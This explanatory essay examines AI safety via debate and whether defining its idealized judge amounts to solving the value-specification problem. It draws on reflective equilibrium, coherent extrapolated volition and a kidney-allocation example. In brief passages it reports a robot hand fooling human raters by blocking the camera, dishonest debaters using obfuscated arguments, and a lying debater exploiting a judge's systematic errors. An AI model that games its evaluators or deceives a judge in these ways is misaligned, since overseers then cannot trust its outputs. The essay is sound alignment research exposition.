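# The idealized judge in AI safety via debate, and whether defining it is the value-specification problem again

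## How does debate work, and what does its judge decide?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of training AI systems. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at the AI company OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way for people to supervise systems that understand a problem better than they do. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the same title (2018) compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors who couldn't diagnose a patient themselves may still be able to tell which doctor has the better argument.

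Since the training rewards winning, the systems learn to say whatever the judge will accept. Real judges are biased, uninformed and short of time. Proponents have therefore described the answer they want as the one an idealized judge would accept, meaning a hypothetical person without those limits. They also hoped debate would spare people from writing down what they value. It is an open question whether anyone can define the idealized judge without writing down those values.

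### The value-specification problem

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes a system better at whatever its numerical reward measures, and somebody has to choose the measure. The value-specification problem is the problem of stating, precisely enough to train on, what people want or ought to want from an AI system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) mentions the news feed as an everyday example of failure. A feed's owners would like to show people articles they are glad to have read, but they train it on clicks and likes because those are much easier to count. The feed becomes very good at collecting clicks, but its training doesn't measure whether readers would, on reflection, have chosen to spend their time that way.

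Adding more rules is unlikely to fix this. Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. By values they mean people's full set of detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness. People are often confident in an intuition but cannot state the rule behind it. Rules about values also depend on facts. A rule that mentions gender only works if the system can recognize gender, and some commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of Black women.

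OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind tried to get round the problem by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from human choices. A person watched two short clips of the robot moving and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program worked out a reward that would explain the person's choices, trained the robot on it, and selected the pairs of clips it was most uncertain about for the person to compare next. About 900 choices were enough, and making them took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied backward roll by a factor that grew with height and a couple of other quantities. The robot trained on that formula also did a backflip, but a less elegant one.

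Researchers expected human verdicts to get round the value-specification problem because people can recognize a good result more readily than they can define one. OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and the person watching the clips never has to say what a backflip is. DeepMind (2017) gave safety as the motive, because a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour, and with human feedback nobody has to specify the goal in advance.

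The method can be no better than the watching person's ability to judge what they see. In another of the 2017 tasks, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Many tasks have no such easy fix. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would take too long to judge whether a single contract did what the client wanted. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect this problem to become widespread once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks.

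A second AI system could help by pointing to a flaw in a few lines of the contract, which a lawyer could then check. But that criticism might be wrong, in which case somebody has to explain why, and the explanation may need checking too. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by extending this process. In debate, two systems keep criticizing each other until what remains in dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

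### The game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

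The debaters can be two copies of one system that improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, the system can give its answer at step 2 and stop, because the purpose of the debates is to shape that answer.

Debate between AIs differs from human debate competitions. No one assigns the debaters sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas a human competitor loses marks for leaving points unanswered. A debater that changes its mind loses the debate.

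Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of this and now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debate ends when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure at earlier stages too and then changed their mind.

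The debate over Alaska and Bali has covered very little of what could be said. It has left out jet lag, beaches and the price of the flight, for example. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater might say next, and the full reason for preferring Bali lies in the whole tree. With ten plausible statements at each of six turns, the tree would hold a million different debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

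One line of argument can be enough for the judge because the debaters chose it. Suppose Alice is good at foreseeing which arguments will succeed. If the heat in Bali had been a winning objection, she would have raised it. That she chose the passport, and lost, is evidence that her other objections would have lost too. A novice at Go uses the same reasoning when watching two professionals. The novice can't tell which moves were good, but can count the score at the end and infer that the winner is probably the stronger player. If the debaters often fail to see which lines would win, the one line that the judge reads is weak evidence about the rest.

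### Equilibrium, and why lying might not pay

Game theorists would usually expect two well-trained debaters to reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. In a very short vacation debate, Alice and Bob each name one destination and say nothing more, and the judge can reliably rank any two destinations. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win. So at equilibrium Alice names the best place, and the judge finds it without comparing all the destinations in the world.

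But "best" here means ranked highest by that judge. A judge who can't stand heat would change the game's equilibrium and the answer the debaters learn to give. For this reason, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, treats the judge as a parameter that fixes the game's payoffs rather than as a third player.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how the right answer depends on the judge. It represents people's true preferences as a function from questions to right answers, which people cannot compute for themselves. Every judge that meets the paper's definition determines exactly one such function, in which the right answer to a question is the one the first debater can get the judge to accept whatever the second debater replies. Choosing a judge therefore determines which answers count as correct,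 although different judges may determine the same function.

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters do not know at first which judge they face and must learn this from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes in total if every verdict is sound, but in which *k* wrong verdicts can force any learner into a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. A learner that sees the right answers directly does much better, and over a long run *k* wrong labels need cause only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, and errors may do less harm in real debates, but they show that a few errors in judging can lead to many more in a system that learns from them.

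Debate is useful only if the debaters tell the truth in equilibrium. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice falsely says that expedited passports take six months. Everything she says afterwards must be consistent with that, and Bob needs to find only one inconsistency. If refuting lies is generally easier than telling them, a debater who lies will lose, and in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An analogy with complexity theory suggests that judges who can check only small steps could then supervise far more capable systems.

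Irving and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting, and it is still unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one way the hypothesis could fail, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may be certain that the argument contains an error but can only guess where it is.

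### True, and useful

A human judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues give a sample in which the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing". Whether expedited passport service takes two weeks depends on the passport office, so judges should settle that question the same way whether they love beaches or glaciers.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a vacation should be in Alaska or Bali. Alice says that Alaska would cost half as much, Bob says that Bali is warm in January, and both are telling the truth. The judge can't determine which statement is more useful by learning more facts about either place. The judge has to weigh money against warmth, which is a small value judgement.

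Sometimes a debater can turn the value judgement back into a question of fact. In Irving and Askell's version of the vacation debate, one debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The reply is a factual claim about the traveller's tastes. This move works well enough when the person has settled tastes and the decision affects nobody else. It works less well for another of Irving and colleagues' sample questions, which asks whether to interview Eve given her résumé. The employer, Eve and the other applicants all have something at stake, and the résumé doesn't show whether two years spent caring for a parent should count against her.

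How much the word "useful" matters depends on the question, and in a debate about a sum it hardly matters. Deciding what is useful involves values whenever there are several true things to choose between and people might care about them differently. Deciding what is true can also involve values, such as when the question is whether a punishment was unfair, but for many questions it doesn't.

The judge's instructions also matter because trained systems will only come close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues write that the systems' behaviour there depends critically on the judge, particularly on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out. They also concede that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a picture but doubt it for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument could move judges away from moral sentiments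 that were wrong at the start. Calling those sentiments wrong requires a standard. If the judge's verdict settles who wins, then calling the verdict wrong means appealing to some better verdict, and so to some better judge.

### Three judges

At this point the word "judge" has begun to cover three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The human judge reads the debate transcript and says which debater won. This judge has opinions, limited education and limited time.

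People are slow and expensive, though, and there may be far more debates than they can read. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. They expect that this model can be less capable than the debaters, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The debaters would then learn mostly from predicted human verdicts rather than actual ones. Some experiments use no human judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker language model judges the answers of a stronger one. Findings about one sort of judge may not hold for another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, while its effect on weaker models ranged from clear gains to losses in accuracy.

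The idealized judge is part of the definition of success and does not read debate transcripts in either role. The Google DeepMind researchers, for example, want feedback as good as a hypothetical person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons and could reflect without limit.

Irving and colleagues suggest testing how well the predictor matches a person by showing both of them the same debate and comparing the verdicts. Nobody can compare a person with the idealized judge this way, so errors in the person's verdict are much harder to detect than errors in the predictor's copy of it. To check whether the person's verdict was right, a researcher first needs some account of what the idealized judge would have said.

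## Who is the idealized judge supposed to be?

Irving and Askell sketch an account of the idealized judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They start from the limits of real people, such as a bias towards their own group. Deciding whether an injury was medical malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions require more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thinking than a person can do.

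Irving and Askell then imagine a person without these limits, who has access to all the knowledge in the world, can think for an arbitrarily long time, and is told about their biases in a way that helps avoid them. They suggest that alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". This definition is attractive because the person already has the values, so it only has to list the limitations to remove.

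They also mention a difficulty that improving one person wouldn't remove. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The right thing may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another. Somebody still has to tell the idealized person which community the question is about, however long that person thinks.

About two weeks later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving compared the target to two older ideas, reflective equilibrium from philosophy and coherent extrapolated volition from AI safety. He used both to mean roughly what a person would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time, considering every counterargument and removing inconsistencies. Irving called this "sort of a definition, but it's kind of a strange one". Nobody can think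 for that long, so nobody can find the answer this way. He wanted a definition that could also run as an algorithm, and hoped to get one by breaking the reasoning into pieces that people could manage.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described reflective equilibrium in 1971 as a way of deciding what to believe about justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. They then look for general principles that would explain those judgements.

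Suppose someone believes that people should always keep their promises, but also that a man on his way to a promised lunch should stop to help at a road accident. The principle and the judgement conflict, so one of them has to change. Most people would add an exception to the principle, but a person could also decide that the judgement was mistaken. They reach equilibrium when they have made enough of these adjustments that their principles and judgements all fit together.

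How much the person's views change depends on how much they consider. In narrow reflective equilibrium, they only tidy up their initial opinions. In wide reflective equilibrium, they consider every principle that might plausibly fit their judgements and all the arguments for each, along with relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may end up with very different views, for instance those of Marx or Nietzsche. Irving and Askell's person, who has all the world's knowledge and no deadline, resembles someone in wide equilibrium.

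Rawls doubted that anyone could ever reach that state. This mattered little to him because he wanted a method, and people can improve their views by comparing a few theories even if they never finish. But Irving and Askell use the end point to define the right answer, so they need it to exist. Rawls also left open whether even a single person has only one equilibrium.

Neither account relies on objective moral truths. Rawls called reflective equilibrium a kind of psychology. Irving and Askell distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some universal sense, and say that nobody can yet use the universal sense to train an AI system.

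### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what goal to give a very powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), introduces it with an example. Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. A helpful friend who knew where the diamond was wouldn't simply hand him box A.

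Fred's volition is much harder to work out when the question is how to program an AI. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would end up with different answers.

Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers cases like the boxes. Thinking faster covers cases where a person would replace a clumsy plan with a better one after another week's thought.

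Yudkowsky explains the part about the people we wish we were by imagining that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is acting because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

Growing up together matters because people's views develop through contact with others. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell.

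The AI would then look for wishes that many people's extrapolated selves share. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a simple majority vote. He also classifies extrapolated wishes by their distance from the actual person. The person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it, would agree with a medium-distance wish only after a long education, and wouldn't understand a long-distance wish at all.

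Yudkowsky would trust our far-future selves more to forbid things than to require them. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not making everyone fill their lives with cheesecake.

Yudkowsky connects the two ideas in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he writes that the task is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and find what has the most coherent support. So the two ideas that Irving mentioned together have different targets, since Rawls's original method gives one person's considered view and Yudkowsky's proposal combines everybody's. Irving and Askell write mainly about one person because, they say, that problem is already hard enough.

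### The proponents' own doubts

Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept when applied to humans. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If people were like that, removing the shell would reveal what they really want. But moral judgements come from a messy combination of many brain areas, and reasoning plays only a limited part, so removing some of the mess might produce a different person instead of a corrected one.

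Irving and Askell find it somewhat reassuring that debate doesn't require a judge with consistent values. Someone who relies on intuition and emotion can still pick a winner between two debaters. This is a good reason to think that the game can run, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether the winner gave the right answer. Irving and Askell themselves describe any alignment scheme as both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of being aligned.

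Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he wouldn't trust reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously". He would reject the conclusion that humanity should lock in its present values because they are so good, even if reflective equilibrium led to it. He hoped debaters could win such debates by arguing that the question is too dangerous or uncertain to answer yet. Irving and Askell expect people to still disagree at reflective equilibrium, and would have an AI system choose actions that are reasonable whoever is right, or hand the question back to people.

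Waiting is safe only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. A driver whose brakes have failed, for example, cannot wait to decide whether to steer left or right. Irving acknowledged that he was assuming humanity's largest ethical choices are less urgent than the driver's.

According to 80,000 Hours's *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), Irving thinks the target would have to include preserving people's access to resources, their political influence and their individuality. Which moral theory to use is also still open. *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from Resolution, the research organization Irving co-founded in 2026, lists "which moral theories should guide model behavior" among the philosophical questions that alignment raises.

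### What the definitions leave open

Anyone using one of these definitions has to decide, at a minimum, whom to idealize, what that person knows, how long they think, what tools and company they have, which of their traits count as biases, and when their reflection ends.

Choosing whom to idealize is hard even for someone who wants to include everybody. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving raised two options. One is to bring each person to reflective equilibrium and then hold a vote, but he worried that idealizing the wrong person could be disastrous. The other is to let ordinary people vote on each debate, but then the group can contradict itself even if none of its members does.

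For example, suppose three judges agree that a hospital should offer a treatment if and only if it works and is affordable. One judge thinks it works and is affordable. Another thinks it works but costs too much. The third thinks it is affordable but doesn't work. They vote two to one that the treatment works, two to one that it is affordable, and two to one that the hospital shouldn't offer it. Irving thought the answer was probably some mixture of the two methods, but didn't know what mixture.

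Yudkowsky would begin with every human being alive and let their combined volition decide whether to add chimpanzees. Infants are a problem for him, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old specifies that it should grow into an ordinary adult. He admits that leaving such matters to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers are still responsible for it.

Giving the judge "all the world's knowledge" leaves open how a person would take that knowledge in. A study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Knowledge can also make a judge worse. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding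 names, and found that the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. An employer who didn't know the name couldn't have held it against the applicant, so an idealized employer must either not know it or be free of the bias.

The phrase "arbitrarily long" doesn't specify an amount of time, and the longer someone thinks, the less they may resemble the person who started. Irving said he expected no magic in decision making, and that a very wise person with a better answer should be able to explain their reasons to him. That would rule out answers at Yudkowsky's long distance. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition that nobody understands, if people could understand the reason for doing so.

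We also have to specify the conditions in which the idealized person thinks, such as whether they are alone with a library or arguing with friends, and whether an AI system helps them. Philosophers have tried involving other people in reflective equilibrium. In one study of social disadvantage, the researchers revised their theory in response to interviews about it. Irving and Askell's idealized person already needs someone to point out their biases, and that someone must know which of the person's traits are biases.

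People disagree about which traits an idealized judge should lose. A mother who would save her own child before two strangers may be showing bias towards her group, or she may be showing love that no improvement should take away. Rawls's tests mostly concern the conditions under which a person judges, such as whether they are upset. He also set aside judgements held with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right views who also feels, hesitantly, that equality has some appeal. Rawls's rule would discard the hesitant feeling and keep the confident views. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes decide which traits to leave out, but the Fred who plans to kill Steve and the Fred who has stopped hating him may want to leave out different traits.

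Finally, somebody has to decide when reflection is over. Rawls's process stops when principles and judgements agree, but a new argument can start it again. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no, but he worries that this would give the past a veto over the future. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000. A Last Judge from 1800 might therefore have refused a change for the better, and one chosen today might do the same.

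### One kidney, two patients

In a hypothetical case, a hospital can give a donated kidney to either a 28-year-old who has waited one year or a 61-year-old who has waited six. Alice argues for the younger patient and Bob for the one who has waited longer. The judge has ten minutes and has read a letter from each patient. The older patient's account of six years on dialysis is very moving, and the judge gives that patient the kidney.

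The judge's answer may change with more time to think. After a month, the judge may be more impressed by the decades of life that the younger patient stands to gain, and switch. After a year, the judge may come to see the waiting list as a kind of promise to the people on it, and switch back. The right answer is therefore the younger patient if the definition allows a month, and the older one if it allows a year.

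More time may not make people better at judging arguments. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. Two of the studies they cite found that time pressure affects this bias, and another didn't.

Suppose instead that the judge still has ten minutes but gets more facts. The kidney would probably last twenty years in the younger patient and eight in the older one, so the judge switches to the younger. Then the judge learns that the older patient will probably die within a year without a transplant, while the younger can safely stay on dialysis for several years. The judge may switch back. Both facts are relevant, but the judge can't learn from either how to weigh a longer benefit against a more urgent need. A judge with all the world's knowledge would also know which patient is richer and which has children,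 and whoever defines the judge has to decide whether those facts should count.

If the judge's emotions are weaker, the letter has less effect, and the judge may count years of life and choose the younger patient. That would be an improvement if the older patient was just the better writer, but a loss if pity made the judge notice that it is unfair to pass someone over after six years. The philosopher Peter Singer distrusts some emotional moral reactions because they evolved for circumstances that no longer exist. But one study that Irving and colleagues cite found less belief bias in people who felt strong negative emotions, so a calmer judge may not reason better.

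If a judge consults other people, the decision may depend on whom the judge consults. Transplant surgeons might emphasize how long the kidney will last and persuade the judge to choose the younger patient. People on the waiting list might say they have planned their lives around the list and persuade the judge to stay with the older one.

Making all four changes wouldn't settle the matter, because their order could affect the verdict. A judge who hears from the people on the list while still able to pity them may adopt a principle about keeping faith with them, and keep it after the pity fades. A judge who became calm first might never adopt it.

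Alice and Bob would both learn to open with the younger patient if they trained with the judge who listened to the surgeons, and with the older patient if they trained with the judge who listened to the people on the list, and neither would have to say anything false in either case.

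## Why might defining this judge bring the value-specification problem back?

To find out which patient Alice and Bob should learn to recommend, a researcher has to decide which of the two judges is closer to the ideal. That seems hard to do without a view about who should get the kidney. The objection is that this difficulty is general, and that specifying debate's idealized judge is itself the unsolved value-specification problem.

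1. The answers that debaters give at equilibrium depend on the judge.
2. Real judges make mistakes, including mistakes about values.
3. The right answer therefore has to be the one an idealized judge would accept.
4. Different ways of idealizing a judge lead to different answers to questions about values.
5. Choosing among these idealizations takes a view of which answers are right.
6. So nobody can define the idealized judge without the account of values that proponents hoped debate would make unnecessary.

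Philosophers have similarly objected that definitions of ideal judges are circular. Proponents of debate have replied that a procedure can replace the definition, that ordinary judges are good enough, or that debate can leave value questions out.

### A judge for every problem

In Theorem 1, Irving and colleagues prove a result that bears on the first premise, at least for debaters who play perfectly. They replace the human judge with H, a computer program that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. H has to be fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

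Suppose Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. If only Alice speaks, she wins when there is some statement *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) is yes, where *q* is the question. If Bob can reply, she needs an *x* for which H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes whatever reply *y* he chooses. Longer debates keep alternating like this, so perfect play gives a yes exactly when the following formula is true:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

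In words, Alice has an opening move such that, however Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H returns yes. Formulas like this can express any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time. This implies Theorem 1, that for any problem in PSPACE, someone can choose a fast judge so that perfect play solves it.

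Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large limit. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and how many in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime. If the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, this takes about a hundred halvings.

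The theorem establishes that for any problem there is a suitable judge, but not that a single judge gives the right answer to every problem. For example, someone who wants to count primes picks a judge who tests for primes, and someone who wants to count square numbers picks a different one.

Suppose the problem is who should get a kidney. One rule gives it to the patient who would gain the most years of life, and another gives it to whoever has waited longest. A computer could easily apply either rule to the patients' records, so the theorem guarantees a judge for each. It also guarantees a judge for the rule that gives the kidney to whoever would gain the fewest years. Debate works with all three judges, in that the debaters end up following the rule the judge was chosen for. A researcher must therefore decide which rule is right before the theorem can help them choose a judge.

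A single judge could check debates about every question in PSPACE, because a computer can translate any such question into a standard kind of logical formula. But "Who should get the kidney?" would translate into a different formula under each of the three rules, so whoever wrote the translation, rather than whoever defined the judge, would have to choose the rule.

Based on the theorem, Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do. They ask whether people are above that threshold. For counting primes, the ability the judge needs is clear. But for allocating kidneys, two judges could both follow every argument correctly and still lead the debaters to favor different patients, because one judge cares more about years of life and the other about honoring the claims of people who have waited.

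"AI Safety via Debate" describes the Go program AlphaZero as a case of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The comparison is good evidence that self-play can produce very strong players. But the rules of Go define winning, so the result under them can't be wrong, whereas a human judge can be mistaken about who deserves a kidney unless we decide that whatever the judge says is right.

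### Judges who make mistakes

The theorem assumes a judge who has little time but never makes an error, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. In a small experiment, they also tested a judge that makes many errors, an image classifier that had to recognize handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. For the debate, two programs, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time.

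When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes fell on many different digits, but in debates the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspect this is because the programs could only reveal pixels that had ink on them. The best way to prove that a digit isn't an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest program couldn't do that. Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, but it also led the liar to the judge's systematic errors.

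The researchers could count the errors because every picture came with a correct label, which questions about values don't have. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving suggested testing debate on questions where people know part of the answer. For example, two résumés that differ only in the name at the top should get the same verdict, even if nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview. Debate has failed if a debater can win by subtly using the name to frighten the judge.

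This example also shows why researchers can't let the real judge's verdict define the right answer, because then discriminating against an applicant would be right whenever a debater talked the judge into it. The target therefore has to be an idealized judge's verdict. Nearly everyone agrees on what idealizing the judge should change in the résumé case, but it is much less clear what it should change about the judge who read the letters from the two kidney patients.

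### Which part is the error?

Suppose that judge decides a hundred cases like the one with the two patients. In half of them, the judge reads letters from both patients, and the older patient's letter is always more moving. In the other half, the judge sees only medical charts, which include how long each patient has waited. The judge always picks the older patient after reading letters and the younger one after reading charts. There are two possible explanations for this pattern.

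| What the judge values | What leads the judge astray | Choice after letters | Choice after charts | Choice with the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | A moving letter distracts the judge from the number of years | Older | Younger | Younger, always |
| Keeping faith with people who have waited | Without a letter, six years is only a number and the judge underrates it | Older | Younger | Older, always |

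Both explanations predict all hundred choices. Someone who accepts the explanation about years of life will idealize the judge by taking the letters away, while someone who accepts the one about waiting will make sure the judge always reads them. The two idealized judges disagree about every case, and no number of further cases of these two kinds would show which idealization was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no experiment can remove the difficulty, even a cleverer one such as giving the judge a dull letter or a week to think. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* scores everything the person might do according to what the person wants. The planner *p*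 turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's biases and good reasoning. An explanation fits the person's behaviour π when *p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given behaviour. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person longer would reveal nothing new.

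A scientist would normally reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. This is the reply that the paper's title rejects. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out, and three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing at all and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
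- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and gets it wrong every time.

These explanations are short because each needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce that behaviour anyway. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. The judge who values years of life but is sometimes distracted by letters would make exactly the same choices as a judge who hates years of life but reasons so badly that they usually choose more of them by mistake. The program describing the second judge is hardly any longer.

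The result depends on describing people in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones, and they argue for this from psychology. In one experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to quantify every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers showed people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

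Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people understand each other fairly well in everyday life. They conclude that people must share some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They prove that nobody can get these assumptions from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer a person's values. But they think that writing down a reasonable division between values and errors "would likely already solve the problem".

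There are two obvious ways to look for more evidence, and both need assumptions of the same kind. One is to ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but their answers are also behaviour, and even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. The other is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the hand against a confident opponent. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Reading the procedure her brain follows might show whether it uses the cards or the opponent's confidence, but we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent each.

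Proponents of debate could fairly answer that they never planned to infer the idealized judge from behaviour. Irving and Askell instead start with a list of limitations, such as ignorance and bias, and remove them from the judge. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and the proof shows that even complete records of how judges behave can't settle this.

### Predicting a judge and improving one

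Christiano, one of debate's three original proponents, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He asks how we could find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after seeing any sequence of events. He calls this the easy version because real researchers have far less to work with, but he thinks it is still wide open.

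Christiano allows that people can solve the problem for narrow tasks. A driver going from one place to another is roughly rational, and treating the driver's mistakes as random noise works well enough. He doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. A system that is supposed to do better than the person needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. So for Christiano the model of the person's errors is "the main affair". He suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that our question wasn't well defined than to supply this model.

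His argument applies directly to the model that predicts judges' verdicts in debate. If its predictions were perfect, emotionally moving letters would change its predicted verdicts exactly as often as they change the real judge's verdicts.

Debate does have one advantage over merely watching people, because the debaters can point out possible errors. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined an agent telling an employer, "You might be biased here", and suggesting that the employer look at education and experience instead of the name. The employer can then apply their own sense of bias, so the researchers don't have to write it down. This could work well for the résumés. In the kidney case, Alice can warn the judge about being swayed by a letter, and Bob can warn about treating six years of dialysis as a number on a chart. Both warnings are sensible, and which one succeeds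 will depend on the judge.

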